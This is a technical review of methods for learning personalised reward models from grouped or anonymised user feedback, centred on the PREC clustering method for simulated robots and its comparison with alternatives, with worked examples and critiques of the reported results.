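Longer answers can partly make up for not knowing who gave each answer. *MoPLEx* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which presents a method for language models, gives an example with four options. In one population, half the people rank them A, B, C, D and half B, A, D, C. In another, half rank them A, B, D, C and half B, A, C, D. Rankings of any two or three options have the same statistics in both populations, so without names, only a full ranking shows whether the people who prefer A to B also prefer C to D. If each answer were linked to a person, asking everyone to choose between A and B and then between C and D would also show this.

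Li and colleagues adapt a rule from *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models* (2016). In this standard model of ranking, a person picks a favourite, then a favourite from what is left, and so on, with higher-scoring options more likely to be picked first. Rankings of m options can't always identify K groups if m ≤ 2K − 1, so two groups need rankings of at least four options, and five groups need at least ten. Few exoskeleton wearers could keep ten walks in mind. When Li and colleagues tested the rule on artificial data with three or four groups, sorting by pairwise choices was no better than guessing, but longer rankings recovered the groups.

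But Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) prove in *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models* that pairwise choices are enough to recover a mixture of two groups, except in special cases that randomly drawn preferences would almost never produce. This is consistent with the rule about ranking length, which implies only that some populations are indistinguishable. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026), a review, distinguishes strict identifiability, which must hold for every population, from generic identifiability, which allows rare exceptions.

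More options help because the number of vote shares grows faster than the number of unknowns. Two groups judging n options have n − 1 relative scores each, plus the share of people in the first group, which makes 2n − 1 unknowns. The data supply one vote share for each of the n(n − 1)/2 pairs. Four options give six shares for seven unknowns, which is too few, and five give ten for nine. But if a population is close to one of the exceptions, telling the groups apart could still take an enormous number of answers. If tastes vary continuously, pairs may never be enough. In the model of *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (2025), pairs contain no information about which preferences go together, so people have to pick the best of three.

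### Learning from an anonymised crowd

In *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback*, Kalra, Novoseller and colleagues (2026) look for directions along which preferences might vary, instead of trying to recover groups. They use each new user's answers to decide which directions matter.

An encoder turns each recording of robot behaviour into a list of numbers. For every comparison, the method subtracts the list for the rejected recording from the list for the preferred one. Principal component analysis then finds the directions in which these differences vary most. The method keeps each direction and its opposite, since some people may like what others dislike. A new user answers a few questions (30 in one test), and directions that predict those answers well get more weight in the user's reward.

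The researchers compared a version that had a record of which crowd member gave each answer with one that didn't. In the hardest tests, a simulated arm worked in a kitchen, and each simulated user wanted one task done, such as opening the microwave.

| Possible tasks | Answers predicted, names known | Answers predicted, no names | Policy success, names known | Policy success, no names | Policy success, one model for all |
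|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 90% | 83% | 33% | 27% |
| 3 | 84% | 83% | 80% | 24% | 18% |
| 4 | 78% | 72% | 66% | 5% | 0% |

Without names, the method still predicted answers fairly well, but its policies mostly failed. The mathematics suggests a reason. Principal component analysis works on the covariance of the differences,

C = mean(d dᵀ) − d̄ d̄ᵀ,

where d̄ is the average difference. Reversing an answer turns d into −d, which leaves d dᵀ unchanged. The crowd's answers therefore affect the directions only through d̄, the average preference. If the crowd splits into opposed camps, d̄ is close to zero and the method finds simply the ways in which the recordings differ most. Sometimes that is good enough. For a simulated arm with four possible targets, both versions predicted about 93% of answers. The version with names can do more because it trains its encoder to place recordings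 that the same person preferred close together. (The two encoders differ in other ways too, so the table isn't a clean measure of what names are worth.)

### Why each user labels different segments

Kim and colleagues' PREC records which user gave each label. Each user labels a small random sample of segments, different from everyone else's. If all 30 users labelled the same 50 segments, the maker could compare users directly by counting how often they agree, but the reward models would be trained on labels for only those 50 segments. Separate samples cover up to 1,500 segments. A kind of stumble that occurs in one segment out of 200 has a 78% chance of being missing from a shared set of 50, but would appear seven or eight times on average among 1,500.

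Exoskeleton wearers would label different segments anyway, since each of them can feel only their own walking.

The drawback is that two users may have no segment in common. If one user calls a fast walk good and another calls a slightly different fast walk bad, the maker can tell that they disagree only if it can recognise the two walks as similar. PREC relies on its encoder to do this.

### An encoder that never sees a label

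The encoder, f, is a neural network shared by all groups. It takes the robot's state s (joint angles, speeds and so on) and its action a (the motor commands) at one instant and turns them into 128 numbers, z. During training, a second network, g, uses z to predict how the state will change by the next instant:

z = f(s, a), with g(z) ≈ s′ − s

where s′ is the next state. Predicting the change is harder than predicting s′ itself, because a robot's state hardly moves in one step and a network could do well by copying s. After training, Kim and colleagues discard g and freeze f. Only then do they use the labels, to sort users into groups and train a small reward head for each group.

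Training the encoder without labels suits robot makers, who have few labels but plenty of recorded data. An exoskeleton that records its state 100 times a second collects 360,000 training examples in an hour of walking without asking its wearer anything. Wrong labels also can't damage an encoder trained this way.

The shared description of behaviour that Park and colleagues proposed in 2024 comes from the preference labels themselves. User i's reward for a recording x is

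rᵢ(x) = ψ(x) · θᵢ

where the features ψ(x) are the shared description and θᵢ holds the user's own weights. Their algorithm searches for the ψ and the θᵢ that together make all users' answers most probable. For this to work well, users' weights must be varied enough to reveal every feature. The advantage is that the features are the ones people judge by. With few or faulty labels, though, errors go into the features and so reach every user.

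PREC's encoder has the opposite weakness, since its training doesn't reward keeping information that doesn't help predict the next movement. Suppose a wearer dislikes a motor that gets hot against the hip. The recording may include the temperature, but the encoder may drop it because it barely affects the next hundredth of a second. In Kim and colleagues' tests, replacing the label-free encoder lowered welfare on all four robots, but those tests used scripted users whose preferences depended only on movement.

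### The test bed

The four robots exist only in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. HalfCheetah and Walker2d have two legs, Hopper has one, and Ant has four. The 50-step segments come from a public collection of recorded motion that ranges from random to expert.

The 30 scripted users each weigh three qualities. For HalfCheetah and Ant, these are stable posture, steady direction and keeping to a target speed. For Hopper and Walker2d, they are low energy use, stable posture and regular gait. A formula scores each segment from 0 to 1 on each quality, and the user labels the segment good if the weighted sum is above 0.5. For example, a segment with scores of 0.7, 0.4 and 0.2 gets 0.56 from a user with weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, who labels it good, but only 0.31 from a user with those weights in reverse order, who labels it bad.

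Each user labels 50 segments, or 100 in the welfare tests on HalfCheetah and Ant. The researchers measure welfare by running each finished policy 20 times and applying the same formula to its motion. They repeat everything with three different samples of users.

Some tests add errors, adapted from *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for learning from imperfect labellers. Each label is subject to one of five kinds, chosen at random:

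| Kind of error | What happens to the label | Lower level | Higher level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stochastic | Depends partly on chance | A perfect segment gets "good" 62% of the time | 56% |
| Myopic | Late steps count for more | Last 10 steps have 65% of the weight | 80% |
| Mistake | Flips | 10% of the time | 20% |
| Skip | Disappears | 10% of the time | 25% |
| Equal | Becomes "half good" near the threshold | Within 0.1 of it | Within 0.2 |

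Together these alter 16% of labels at the lower level and 28% at the higher. The increase is much less serious than it sounds, because most of it comes from skipped, half-good and myopic labels. Chance and mistakes reverse only two or three percentage points more of the labels. In *B-Pref*, learning methods often coped with skipped and equal answers but did badly with wrong ones.

For comparison, *Similarity as Reward Alignment* (2025) cites a typical disagreement rate of about 25% between human labellers. If all of that disagreement came from mistakes, each labeller would be wrong about 15% of the time. But some of it may come from lasting differences in taste, which grouping is meant to find.

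### What scripted users leave out

Scripted users can judge any segment, however short. Kharyal and colleagues, who also used Hopper, found 50-step clips too short for people to assess, so they showed clips of up to 200 steps. At the simulator's standard settings, 50 steps of Hopper last 0.4 seconds. Real users labelling segments this short might make errors that none of the five types covers.

People also notice things that a formula misses. In *Residual Reward Models* (2025), five volunteers compared segments with the official score displayed above each one. In some pairs, most volunteers still chose the lower-scoring segment because the other looked clumsy. This can't happen with scripted users. The same formula produces their labels and measures their satisfaction, so tests with them can't show whether labels capture what people want.

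It is unclear how much this affects the amount of data needed. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), an early study of the method, human labels for Atari games often worked about as well as 40% fewer synthetic labels. At that rate, 50 human labels would be worth about 30 synthetic ones. Kharyal and colleagues found only a small gap between policies trained on human and simulated ratings.

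The shared threshold of 0.5 may be the most important simplification for grouping. Two real wearers could want the same thing from an exoskeleton while one accepts nearly every walk and the other hardly any. PREC might then group them by strictness, and the maker would validate two policies for people who needed only one. Lenient users also provide little information for grouping. If real wearers were as positive as the prompted users of Coroiu and colleagues, only three or four of 50 labels would be "bad". Kim and colleagues leave tests with real people and physical robots to future work.

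## Sorting users into groups while learning what each group wants

The maker has an encoder and a few dozen labels from each user. To train a reward model for a group, it has to know who belongs to the group, but to sort users into groups, it needs some idea of what each group likes. PREC starts with rough reward models, then alternates between sorting users by the current models and refitting the models to the sorted users. Statisticians call this method expectation-maximisation (EM) and have used it since the 1970s for problems with hidden groups.

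### One round of sorting and refitting

The maker chooses K and creates K reward heads, the small networks that turn the encoder's 128 numbers into a score. Kim and colleagues build each head from three networks and average their outputs, which makes the scores less erratic when labels are few. They train each head for six passes through its labels before sorting users for the first time. They don't specify which users' labels each head starts with, although this can matter a lot.

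In the sorting step, every head predicts all of a user's labels. The likelihood L_ik measures how well head k explains the labels of user i. It is the product, over all the user's segments, of the probability that the head gave to the label the user chose:

L_ik = (p if the label is "good", 1 − p if it is "bad"), multiplied over all segments

where p is the head's probability of "good" for that segment. The probability that user i belongs to group k is then

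γ_ik = ρ_k L_ik / (ρ_1 L_i1 + … + ρ_K L_iK)

where ρ_k is the prior, the probability of group k before anyone has looked at the user's labels. The user joins the group with the highest γ. Here is the calculation for a user with three labels and two heads, A and B:

| Segment | User's label | "Good" according to A | "Good" according to B | A's probability for the label | B's probability for the label |
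|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Good | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 2 | Bad | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| 3 | Good | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| **Product** | | | | **0.392** | **0.080** |

With equal priors, group A has a posterior probability of 0.392 / (0.392 + 0.080), or 83%, so the user is assigned to it. The assignment would change only if the prior made B at least 4.9 times as probable as A.

With 50 labels, the prior hardly matters. If the evidence continued at the same rate, the odds in favour of A would be about 300 billion to 1. Even if A typically gave the user's labels a probability of 0.60 and B gave them 0.55, the odds after 50 labels would be about 78 to 1. This confidence can be misleading because the formula assumes that the user belongs to one of the K groups. It can assign a user whose tastes lie between two groups to one of them with near-certainty.

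In the refitting step, each head trains on everybody's labels, but those of its own group count much more. Kim and colleagues call this a leaky update. The weight of user i's labels in training head k is

ω_ik = max(assigned_ik, 0.05)

where assigned_ik is 1 if the user is in group k and 0 if not. Suppose 30 users with 50 labels each form three equal groups. Each head trains on 500 labels from its own group at full weight and 1,000 labels from outsiders, which together count as much as 50. Outsiders therefore contribute 9% of the total, and more if the group is smaller. Without a leak, a head that temporarily had only a couple of users could fit their labels too closely, including the mistakes, and then explain nobody else's labels in the next sorting.

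Ordinary "soft" EM would use γ as the weight, so the example user's labels would count 0.83 for head A and 0.17 for head B. With the leak they count 1 and 0.05. For a user with 50 labels, γ is usually close to 1 or 0, so the leak gives that user more influence on the other group's head than soft EM would. Kim and colleagues explain in their appendix that a larger leak moves the heads towards a single model for everybody, which is a more accurate description than the compromise between hard and soft sorting they first present.

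They run eight rounds, each with one sorting and three more passes through the labels.

### From reward heads to policies

Each finished head then scores the same collection of stored motion, and the maker trains one policy for each group on those scores. Kim and colleagues use implicit Q-learning, a standard method for learning from stored data. It calculates each stored action's advantage, which is the estimated reward that follows the action minus a somewhat optimistic estimate of the reward the robot usually gets from that situation. The policy learns to imitate the stored actions, each weighted by e^(3 × advantage), capped at 100. An action with an advantage of 0.5 counts about 4.5 times as much as one with an advantage of zero, and one with −0.5 counts about 0.22 times as much.

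The method never has to estimate the value of actions missing from the data, but it can't give a group a gait unlike anything in the stored motion, even if the group's labels clearly indicate a preference for one.

PREC sorts users by how well each head predicts their labels, before any policy exists. So head A could predict a user's labels best even though the user would prefer the policy trained on head B. Some other methods avoid this by sorting users by how much reward each policy would earn from them.

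### What the convergence theorem proves

The logarithm of the likelihood of all the labels, taking every possible group membership into account, is

ℓ = sum over users of ln(ρ_1 L_i1 + … + ρ_K L_iK)

PREC doesn't maximise ℓ directly. It raises a lower bound on ℓ,

F = sum over users and groups of q_ik × ln(ρ_k L_ik / q_ik)

where q_ik is the leaky weight ω_ik divided by 1 + 0.05(K − 1), so that each user's weights add up to 1. For the example user, ℓ is −1.44. F is −1.51 if the user joins group A and −2.95 if the user joins group B.

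Kim and colleagues prove that F never falls. Sorting each user into the most probable group gives the highest possible F while the heads are fixed. Refitting with the groups fixed then lowers the weighted penalties, which raises F. Because F can't exceed ℓ, and ℓ can't exceed zero, the values of F must converge.

The proof keeps the priors fixed, so it doesn't cover a maker who adjusts them along the way or moves users to keep groups equal in size. It also assumes that refitting never makes the fit worse. In practice, the heads train on small random batches with parts of the network switched off at random, so refitting can occasionally make the fit worse. The theorem also holds when the leak is zero, so it gives no reason to use the leak.

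The leak can make F a worse approximation of ℓ. Kim and colleagues write that a smaller leak widens the gap between the two, and this is true for the example user, where the gap is 0.19 without a leak and 0.07 with one. But with 50 labels of similar quality, the gap would be practically zero without a leak and about 1.1 with one.

More importantly, the theorem doesn't show that PREC finds the best grouping. Imagine four users who each label ten quick walks and ten high-stepping walks:

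| User | Quick walks called good | High-stepping walks called good |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 6 |
| 2 | 9 | 4 |
| 3 | 1 | 6 |
| 4 | 1 | 4 |

The obvious division is by speed, with users 1 and 2 in one group and 3 and 4 in the other. Suppose instead that PREC starts with users 1 and 3 together and 2 and 4 together. Both heads learn that half of quick walks are good. One head learns that 60% of high-stepping walks are good, and the other 40%. Every user fits their own head slightly better than the other, so no user switches groups and the procedure stops. The total penalty is 54.6, compared with 40.7 for the division by speed. A leak of 0.05 changes the 60% and 40% to 59% and 41%, and still no user switches.

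The usual remedy is to run the procedure from several starting points and keep the result that fits best. Kim and colleagues don't report doing this. Even the best-fitting groups may not be the true ones, since some groupings fit well by luck when there are few labels per user.

### Sorting first and learning afterwards

A simpler approach is to estimate each user's preferences separately, sort the estimates into groups, and then train a reward model for each group. Kim and colleagues compared PREC with four methods that sort first, and with random groups. Each method received 50 labels from each of 30 scripted users, whose preferences were arranged in different ways, from two clear camps to a random spread.

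Three of the four methods use K-means, a standard method that places K centres among the users, assigns each user to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the middle of its users, and repeats the last two steps until nothing changes. The simplest of the three compares the segments that users liked and disliked. The other two are given each segment's scores on the three qualities the scripted users care about, an advantage no real maker would have. One takes the difference between the average scores of a user's liked and disliked segments, and the other uses logistic regression to estimate how much weight the user gives each quality. The fourth method trains a small neural network for each user and groups users whose networks score segments similarly.

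The silhouette score measures how well the resulting groups separate users. For each user, let a be the average distance to the other members of the group and b the average distance to members of the nearest other group. The user's score is

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

A user with a = 0.2 and b = 0.5 scores 0.6. Scores near 1 mean tight, well-separated groups, and a negative score means that the user is closer to another group than to their own. Kim and colleagues measured the distances between users' true weights, which they could do only because they had written the users themselves. The averages over the four simulated robots were:

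| Method | K = 2 | K = 3 | K = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random groups | 0.03 | −0.08 | −0.22 |
| Separate network for each user | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.12 |
| K-means on liked and disliked segments | 0.56 | 0.47 | 0.22 |
| K-means on average qualities | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.23 |
| K-means on fitted weights | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.27 |
| PREC | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.54 |

With two groups, PREC had hardly any lead. Its silhouette score on Walker2d was 0.625, below all three K-means methods, the best of which scored 0.643. On Hopper, it also trailed 400 to 441 on the Calinski–Harabasz index, which compares the spread between groups with the spread within them. With five groups, PREC's silhouette score was twice that of the best alternative, though its lead was smallest on Walker2d (0.365 to 0.254).

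Kim and colleagues attribute the difference to weak individual estimates, and a simple calculation supports this explanation. Sorting a user into one of five groups takes at most 2.3 bits of information, which a few informative labels can supply if the five heads are good. Learning the user's reward from scratch takes far more. PREC relies on one user's labels alone only to choose that user's group, and it learns the rewards from pooled labels. The method that trains a separate network for each user has to learn the whole reward from that user's labels, and its scores are the lowest apart from those of random groups.

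It is harder to explain why K-means on fitted weights does so poorly with five groups, since it estimates only three numbers per user from 50 error-free labels. One possible explanation is that PREC left some heads without users. None of the clearly divided populations had five camps, so K-means with five centres had to split real camps, which lowers the silhouette score. PREC can avoid this by leaving a head empty. On Ant, its score rose from 0.616 with three groups to 0.654 with five. Leaving heads empty would be sensible, but it isn't the same as finding five distinct groups. The published results don't include group sizes, so they can't confirm or rule out this explanation. They also don't include K-means on the true weights, which would have shown how high a good five-way split can score.

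The four robots also aren't independent tests. Random grouping has identical scores on all of them, which suggests that the same users judged every robot.

In *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity*, Shashidhar, Mishra and Kotecha (2026) ran a small test of sorting users before training reward models, using 21 workers' comparisons of text summaries. They trained a language model to predict the workers' choices while learning a list of 16 numbers for each worker, divided the workers into two groups by those numbers, and trained a separate reward model for each group. The two models correctly predicted 53.2% and 52.7% of choices, compared with 52.1% for one model trained on everybody and 50% for guessing. Gains this small could be due to chance, and Shashidhar and colleagues don't report how the single model did on each group separately or how two randomly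 chosen groups would have compared, so it isn't clear that the sorting helped.

### What each part of PREC contributes

Kim and colleagues tested which parts of PREC matter by removing the leak, replacing the pre-trained encoder with an ordinary network, and making both changes together. The table gives utilitarian (mean) welfare, averaged over runs with two, three and five groups.

| Version | HalfCheetah | Ant | Hopper | Walker2d |
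|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full PREC | 0.798 | 0.468 | 0.766 | 0.577 |
| Without the leak | 0.790 | 0.436 | 0.747 | 0.551 |
| Without the pre-trained encoder | 0.784 | 0.417 | 0.643 | 0.512 |
| Without either | 0.786 | 0.413 | 0.680 | 0.482 |

The full method achieves the highest utilitarian welfare on every robot, and also does best by egalitarian and Nash welfare. The encoder contributes more than the leak, since removing it lowers utilitarian welfare by 2 to 16%, compared with 1 to 7% for the leak. The leak matters more to the worst-off users on Walker2d, whose mean satisfaction falls from 0.481 to 0.364 without it. The results are averaged over different values of K, so they don't show whether the leak helps mainly when there are many small groups, the case it was designed for.

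On two of the four robots, HalfCheetah and Hopper, removing only the encoder gave worse results on all three measures of welfare than removing both the encoder and the leak, although Kim and colleagues write that removing both gives the weakest version. Adding the leak to the ordinary network therefore reduced welfare, slightly on HalfCheetah and by 0.037 on Hopper. A maker who uses a different encoder can't assume that a leak of 0.05 will help.

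For Ant without either part, Kim and colleagues report a Nash welfare of 0.421 and a utilitarian welfare of 0.413, but one of these numbers must be wrong. Nash welfare is a geometric mean, which can never exceed the ordinary mean of the same numbers (here, the utilitarian welfare), even after averaging over runs. For example, satisfactions of 0.2 and 0.8 have a geometric mean of 0.4 and an ordinary mean of 0.5. The error probably doesn't affect the ranking, since the full method's 0.427 is higher than even the reported 0.421.

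### The same idea for language models

Kim and colleagues describe learning groups and rewards together as novel, to the best of their knowledge. But Park and colleagues had published a very similar method for language models two years earlier, building on work about training models across many devices. They choose K reward models to maximise

sum over users of the highest ln L_ik among the K models

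which is the bound F with equal priors and no leak, apart from a constant. Their practical algorithm starts each of the K models with the data of one randomly chosen user. In each round it draws K users at random, moves each to the model that best explains their choices, and trains the models briefly on those users. At the end it sorts everybody once more. It skips the reward models and trains the language models directly on people's comparisons.

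*The Sign Estimator* (2025) also alternates between hard sorting and refitting, but it then averages the K models into one, using the groups only to get a better population model. PREC's own contributions are the leak, the encoder trained without labels, and the application to robots with good/bad feedback.

Park and colleagues tested their approach on the five people who had compared the most summaries in a public collection. They used 5,373 comparisons from each person and sorted the people into two groups. With the larger of two language models, the group models predicted choices significantly better than a single model did. However, this test had far fewer people, and far more data from each, than a setting with 30 users and 50 labels per user.

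They also prove a limit on how far the group policies fall short of the best policy for each user. With n comparisons per user and d features in the shared description of behaviour, the average shortfall is at most

C × (d K ln(n/d) / n + D² + further terms)^(1/4)

where C is a constant and D measures how much users' answers differ from those of their group. The first term grows with K, because more models have to learn from the same data, while D shrinks as groups become more alike.

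This theorem doesn't show that pooling saves data. The first term of the limit depends on the number of comparisons per user, so adding users to a group doesn't reduce it. Because of the fourth root, halving that term takes roughly 16 times as many comparisons, whereas halving Park and colleagues' limit for individual models takes only four times as many. They explain that the proof for group models has to allow for every possible way of sorting the users. In practice, group models may do much better than the limit.

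### The harm from pooling unlike users

A stronger case for pooling comes from Liu, Ghaffari and colleagues (2025), in *Offline Clustering of Preference Learning with Active-data Augmentation*. They study users who fall into an unknown number of groups and have already given all their comparisons. Their method sorts first. It estimates each user's weights along with a margin of error, which depends on the kind of behaviour the user's comparisons cover worst. It then links two users if

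distance between their estimated weights < γ̂ − α × (sum of their two margins)

where γ̂ is a threshold that the maker sets and α is a caution factor of at least 1. If γ̂ is 0.8, α is 1 and both margins are 0.2, the method links users whose estimates are less than 0.4 apart. If both margins are 0.3, the estimates have to be within 0.2. Each user's final model learns from their own comparisons and those of everyone linked to them.

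When everyone's comparisons cover all kinds of behaviour reasonably well, the shortfall from the best policy is at most proportional to

√(1/N) + γ̂ √η

where N is the number of pooled comparisons and η is the share that comes from users with different preferences. The first term is noise and the second is bias. The formula leaves out constants, so the figures below, for a threshold of 0.2, only illustrate its shape.

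| Comparisons used | Share from unlike users | Noise | Bias | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 of the user's own | 0% | 0.141 | 0 | 0.141 |
| 500 pooled | 0% | 0.045 | 0 | 0.045 |
| 500 pooled | 20% | 0.045 | 0.089 | 0.134 |
| 5,000 pooled | 20% | 0.014 | 0.089 | 0.104 |

Pooling comparisons with users who want the same thing cuts the total by two-thirds. If a fifth of the pooled comparisons come from users who want something else, nearly all of that gain disappears, and even ten times as much data with the same mix recovers little of it. The user would do better with 500 comparisons of their own, if they were willing to provide that many.

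A maker can avoid the bias by setting the threshold γ̂ below the smallest difference between any two groups, but it rarely knows that difference. A strict threshold also leaves more users unlinked. If preferences vary continuously, no two users strictly belong to the same group, so all pooling adds some bias. Liu, Ghaffari and colleagues recommend a fairly small threshold in that case, because a little bias can be worth a large reduction in noise.

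The guarantee is of little use with very little data. For 30 users with three weights and 50 comparisons each, the formula gives a margin of about 6 at best, at 95% confidence. Under the method's assumptions, no two users' weights can be more than 2 apart, so no meaningful threshold would link any users. The margin is evidently much larger than it needs to be, because the method worked in experiments with a few hundred comparisons per user and many more weights.

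In one of these, 42 people had each given over 1,000 judgements of text summaries. The shortfall from the best policy, which the researchers had to estimate from the same people's full data, was 83% smaller than with a single model, 86% smaller than with individual models and 62% smaller than with K-means. On artificial data with eight groups, the advantage over K-means was 88%, but K-means had to use about six groups, the square root of the number of users. The advantage over individual models was only 3%, though clearer when comparisons were scarce.

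The researchers also let their method ask one user 500 more questions, choosing those the pooled data contained the least information about. On the summaries, the resulting shortfall was 58% smaller than with 500 random questions.

PREC puts every user in a group, even when two heads fit the user's labels almost equally well. Liu, Ghaffari and colleagues' method leaves such users on their own, which is safer for the users but awkward for a maker with a limited budget for validation. The links between users also don't form neat groups. If user X is linked to Y and Y to Z, but X isn't linked to Z, all three learn from different pools and may need three different policies. To end up with K policies, the maker would still have to merge some of these pools, which would bring back some of the bias.

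### Users who agree on the order but not on the pass mark

Calling users in different groups "unlike" can also overstate their differences. PREC might separate two wearers who differ only in strictness, even though they rank every walk in the same order.

*Black-Box Test-Time Personalization* (2026), a theoretical paper on choosing among candidate outputs for many users, groups people by their ranking alone. User i's reward for an output x is

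f_i(x) = φ_i(r(x))

where r is the ranking score that the whole group shares and φ_i is any function that increases with r. The function φ_i can differ from user to user and captures how strongly each one reacts. Users in the same group can then pool their data even though their rewards differ.

PREC could borrow a simple version of this by learning one extra number for each user, a leniency b_i, and predicting the user's labels with

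p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(R + b_i)))

where R is the group head's score for the segment. For a segment with R = 0, a lenient wearer with b = 2 would say "good" 88% of the time and a strict one with b = −2 only 12% of the time, yet both could share a head. The extra number costs little, since 50 labels are enough for a rough estimate of how often someone says "good".

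## When groups beat a single model or individual models

Sharing a reward model among more users reduces noise but adds bias, so whether groups beat the alternatives depends heavily on how many labels each user gives. An imaginary robot with a single setting shows how.

### A toy model with one setting

Suppose the setting is the moment in the stride when the motor pushes hardest, on a scale from 0 to 1, and N users have ideal settings spaced evenly along it. Each user gives m labels, each equal to their ideal setting plus a random error of variance 1, so a single label is very unreliable. A user's loss is the squared distance between the setting they get and the one they want.

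An individual model averages the user's own labels, so its expected squared error is 1/m.

For K groups, assume that the maker sorts users without error, so each group covers a stretch of length 1/K. The best shared setting is the middle of the stretch, and the average squared distance from it to the members' ideals is 1/(12K²). The maker also has to estimate that middle from the group's Nm/K labels, which adds K/(Nm). The total is

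error = 1/(12K²) + K/(Nm)

and K = 1 gives the error of a single model for everybody. For 30 users, the errors are:

| Labels per user | Single model | Five groups | Individual models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.087 | 0.020 | 0.100 |
| 50 | 0.084 | 0.0067 | 0.020 |
| 250 | 0.083 | 0.0040 | 0.0040 |
| 500 | 0.083 | 0.0037 | 0.0020 |

With 10 labels, five group models have less than a quarter of the error of either a single model or individual models. The single model hardly improves with more labels because nearly all of its error comes from differences between users. Individual models become more accurate than the single model at 12 labels and match the five group models at 250, the solution to 1/m = 1/300 + 1/(6m).

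The error is lowest when K, the number of groups, is the cube root of Nm/6. For 30 users, that is about 4 groups at 10 labels, 6 at 50 and 14 at 500. Doubling the best number of groups therefore takes eight times as many labels. At 500 labels, five groups have a higher error than individual models only because the maker has stopped at five. Fifteen pairs of neighbours would have an error of 0.0014, which is lower than that of individual models.

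### What sorting errors change

Error-free sorting is a generous assumption. With 10 labels, a user's average is typically off by about 0.32, while each of the five groups is only 0.2 wide. If the maker already knows the best setting for each group and only has to match each user to the setting closest to their average, the error at 10 labels is 0.060 instead of 0.020, and individual models overtake the groups at about 70 labels instead of 250.

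There is also an easy way to improve the individual models. Users' ideals vary around the population average with a variance of 1/12, so that average is as good a guide to one user as 12 of the user's own labels. The maker can count it as 12 extra labels:

estimate = (m × own average + 12 × population average) / (m + 12)

This reduces the error from 1/m to 1/(m + 12).

| Labels per user | Five groups, sorted without error | Five groups, sorted by labels | Individual models | Individual models pulled towards the average |
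|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.020 | 0.060 | 0.100 | 0.045 |
| 50 | 0.0067 | 0.018 | 0.020 | 0.016 |
| 250 | 0.0040 | 0.0065 | 0.0040 | 0.0038 |
| 500 | 0.0037 | 0.0049 | 0.0020 | 0.0020 |

When the maker has to sort users by their labels, individual models that borrow from the population do better than five groups at every budget in the table. This is almost inevitable in this toy model, because placing a user in a group only gives a coarser version of the estimate already available from the labels and the population average. Error-free sorting adds information that no real maker has.

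A robot's reward model has thousands of parameters, and averaging two neural networks doesn't generally produce a sensible network. Pooling labels helps more with a model this large, because every group member's labels help it learn, for example, that a wobble at heel strike is bad. Experiments are needed to show whether grouping or some form of borrowing works better.

### PREC against five alternatives

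Kim and colleagues compared PREC, with two, three and five groups, against five other ways of using the same labels. They differ in how much users share:

| Method | What all users share | What is specific to a user |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled | The whole reward model | Nothing |
| RLDHP | The whole reward model, with limits on how far conflicting labels can distort it | Nothing |
| PREC | The encoder | The choice of group, and so of reward head |
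| IdEmb | The network | A list of numbers learned for that user |
| VPL | The network | A code calculated from that user's labels |
| Indiv | Nothing | The whole reward model |

According to the main text, PREC with three or five groups had the highest utilitarian, egalitarian and Nash welfare on all four robots when each scripted user gave 50 or 100 error-free labels. The caption to the results has a weaker claim, that PREC had "near-best performance across most environments and metrics". RLDHP tended to do better than Pooled but worse than PREC. The pattern was largely the same when the researchers altered 16% or 28% of the labels.

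With only three samples of users, a 95% confidence interval for the average extends about 2.5 standard deviations either way, so small differences between methods are weak evidence that one is better. The advantage of grouping users recurs across robots, and that pattern is more convincing than the result on any one robot.

It is less clear that grouping caused PREC's better results. PREC also uses a pre-trained encoder, and its welfare is lower without it. The rebuilt IdEmb works directly on the robot's raw states and actions, and Kim and colleagues don't say that Pooled or Indiv had the encoder. A fairer test would give every method the encoder and change only how users share reward heads.

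Kim and colleagues also had to adapt three of the methods they tested against PREC. RLDHP originally learned from comparisons while the robot practised, VPL also used comparisons, and IdEmb came from text classification. All three now learn from good/bad labels on stored motion. The changes seem reasonable and keep the central idea of each method, but Kim and colleagues don't report how they tuned the new versions. A method often works less well in a new setting until it has been tuned, and they designed PREC for this one.

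### From 10 labels to 500

On Hopper, Kim and colleagues also varied the number of labels per user from 10 to 500. With 10 to 50 labels, PREC did much better than both Pooled and Indiv. But they also report that Pooled had the highest or nearly the highest egalitarian welfare when labels were few, so PREC's clear lead over Pooled must have been in utilitarian and Nash welfare.

Individual models improved steadily with more labels at every level of label error. At 500 labels they had the highest utilitarian and Nash welfare, ahead of every version of PREC. The toy model predicts this reversal, but its figure of 250 labels, or 70 with realistic sorting, isn't a forecast for Hopper, because a good/bad label on a segment carries a different amount of information from a noisy reading of a setting.

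The single model's egalitarian welfare fell sharply between 100 and 500 labels. The toy model doesn't predict this drop, because in it more labels never hurt. Kim and colleagues attribute the drop to increasingly diverse and conflicting preferences, but the number of users stayed at 30, so the extra labels came from the same mix of preferences.

A more likely explanation is that the policy came to favor some actions more strongly. A reward model with few labels gives most actions similar scores, so the policy imitates the recorded motion almost indiscriminately, which suits no user especially well or badly. As labels accumulate, the scores spread out and the policy concentrates on the actions the majority likes. Kim and colleagues could check this by measuring how far each policy departs from the recorded motion. If this explanation is right, a maker with a single policy may not help its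 worst-served users by collecting more feedback.

Few makers will get 500 labels from each user. A user working at the pace of Kharyal and colleagues' participants would need two to four sessions of about an hour each, and an exoskeleton wearer would have to walk for every label. A device that people wear daily could collect that many over several months by asking a few questions a day, as long as their preferences didn't change.

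### A code for each user

The main competitors to grouping train one model on everybody's feedback and adapt it to each user with a small amount of extra information. In VPL (variational preference learning), which Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, that information is a code z, a short list of numbers. One network reads a user's answers and estimates z, along with how uncertain it is. A second network gives the reward r(s, z) for a robot state s and a user with that code. Training maximises

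average ln(probability of the user's answers given z) − β × KL

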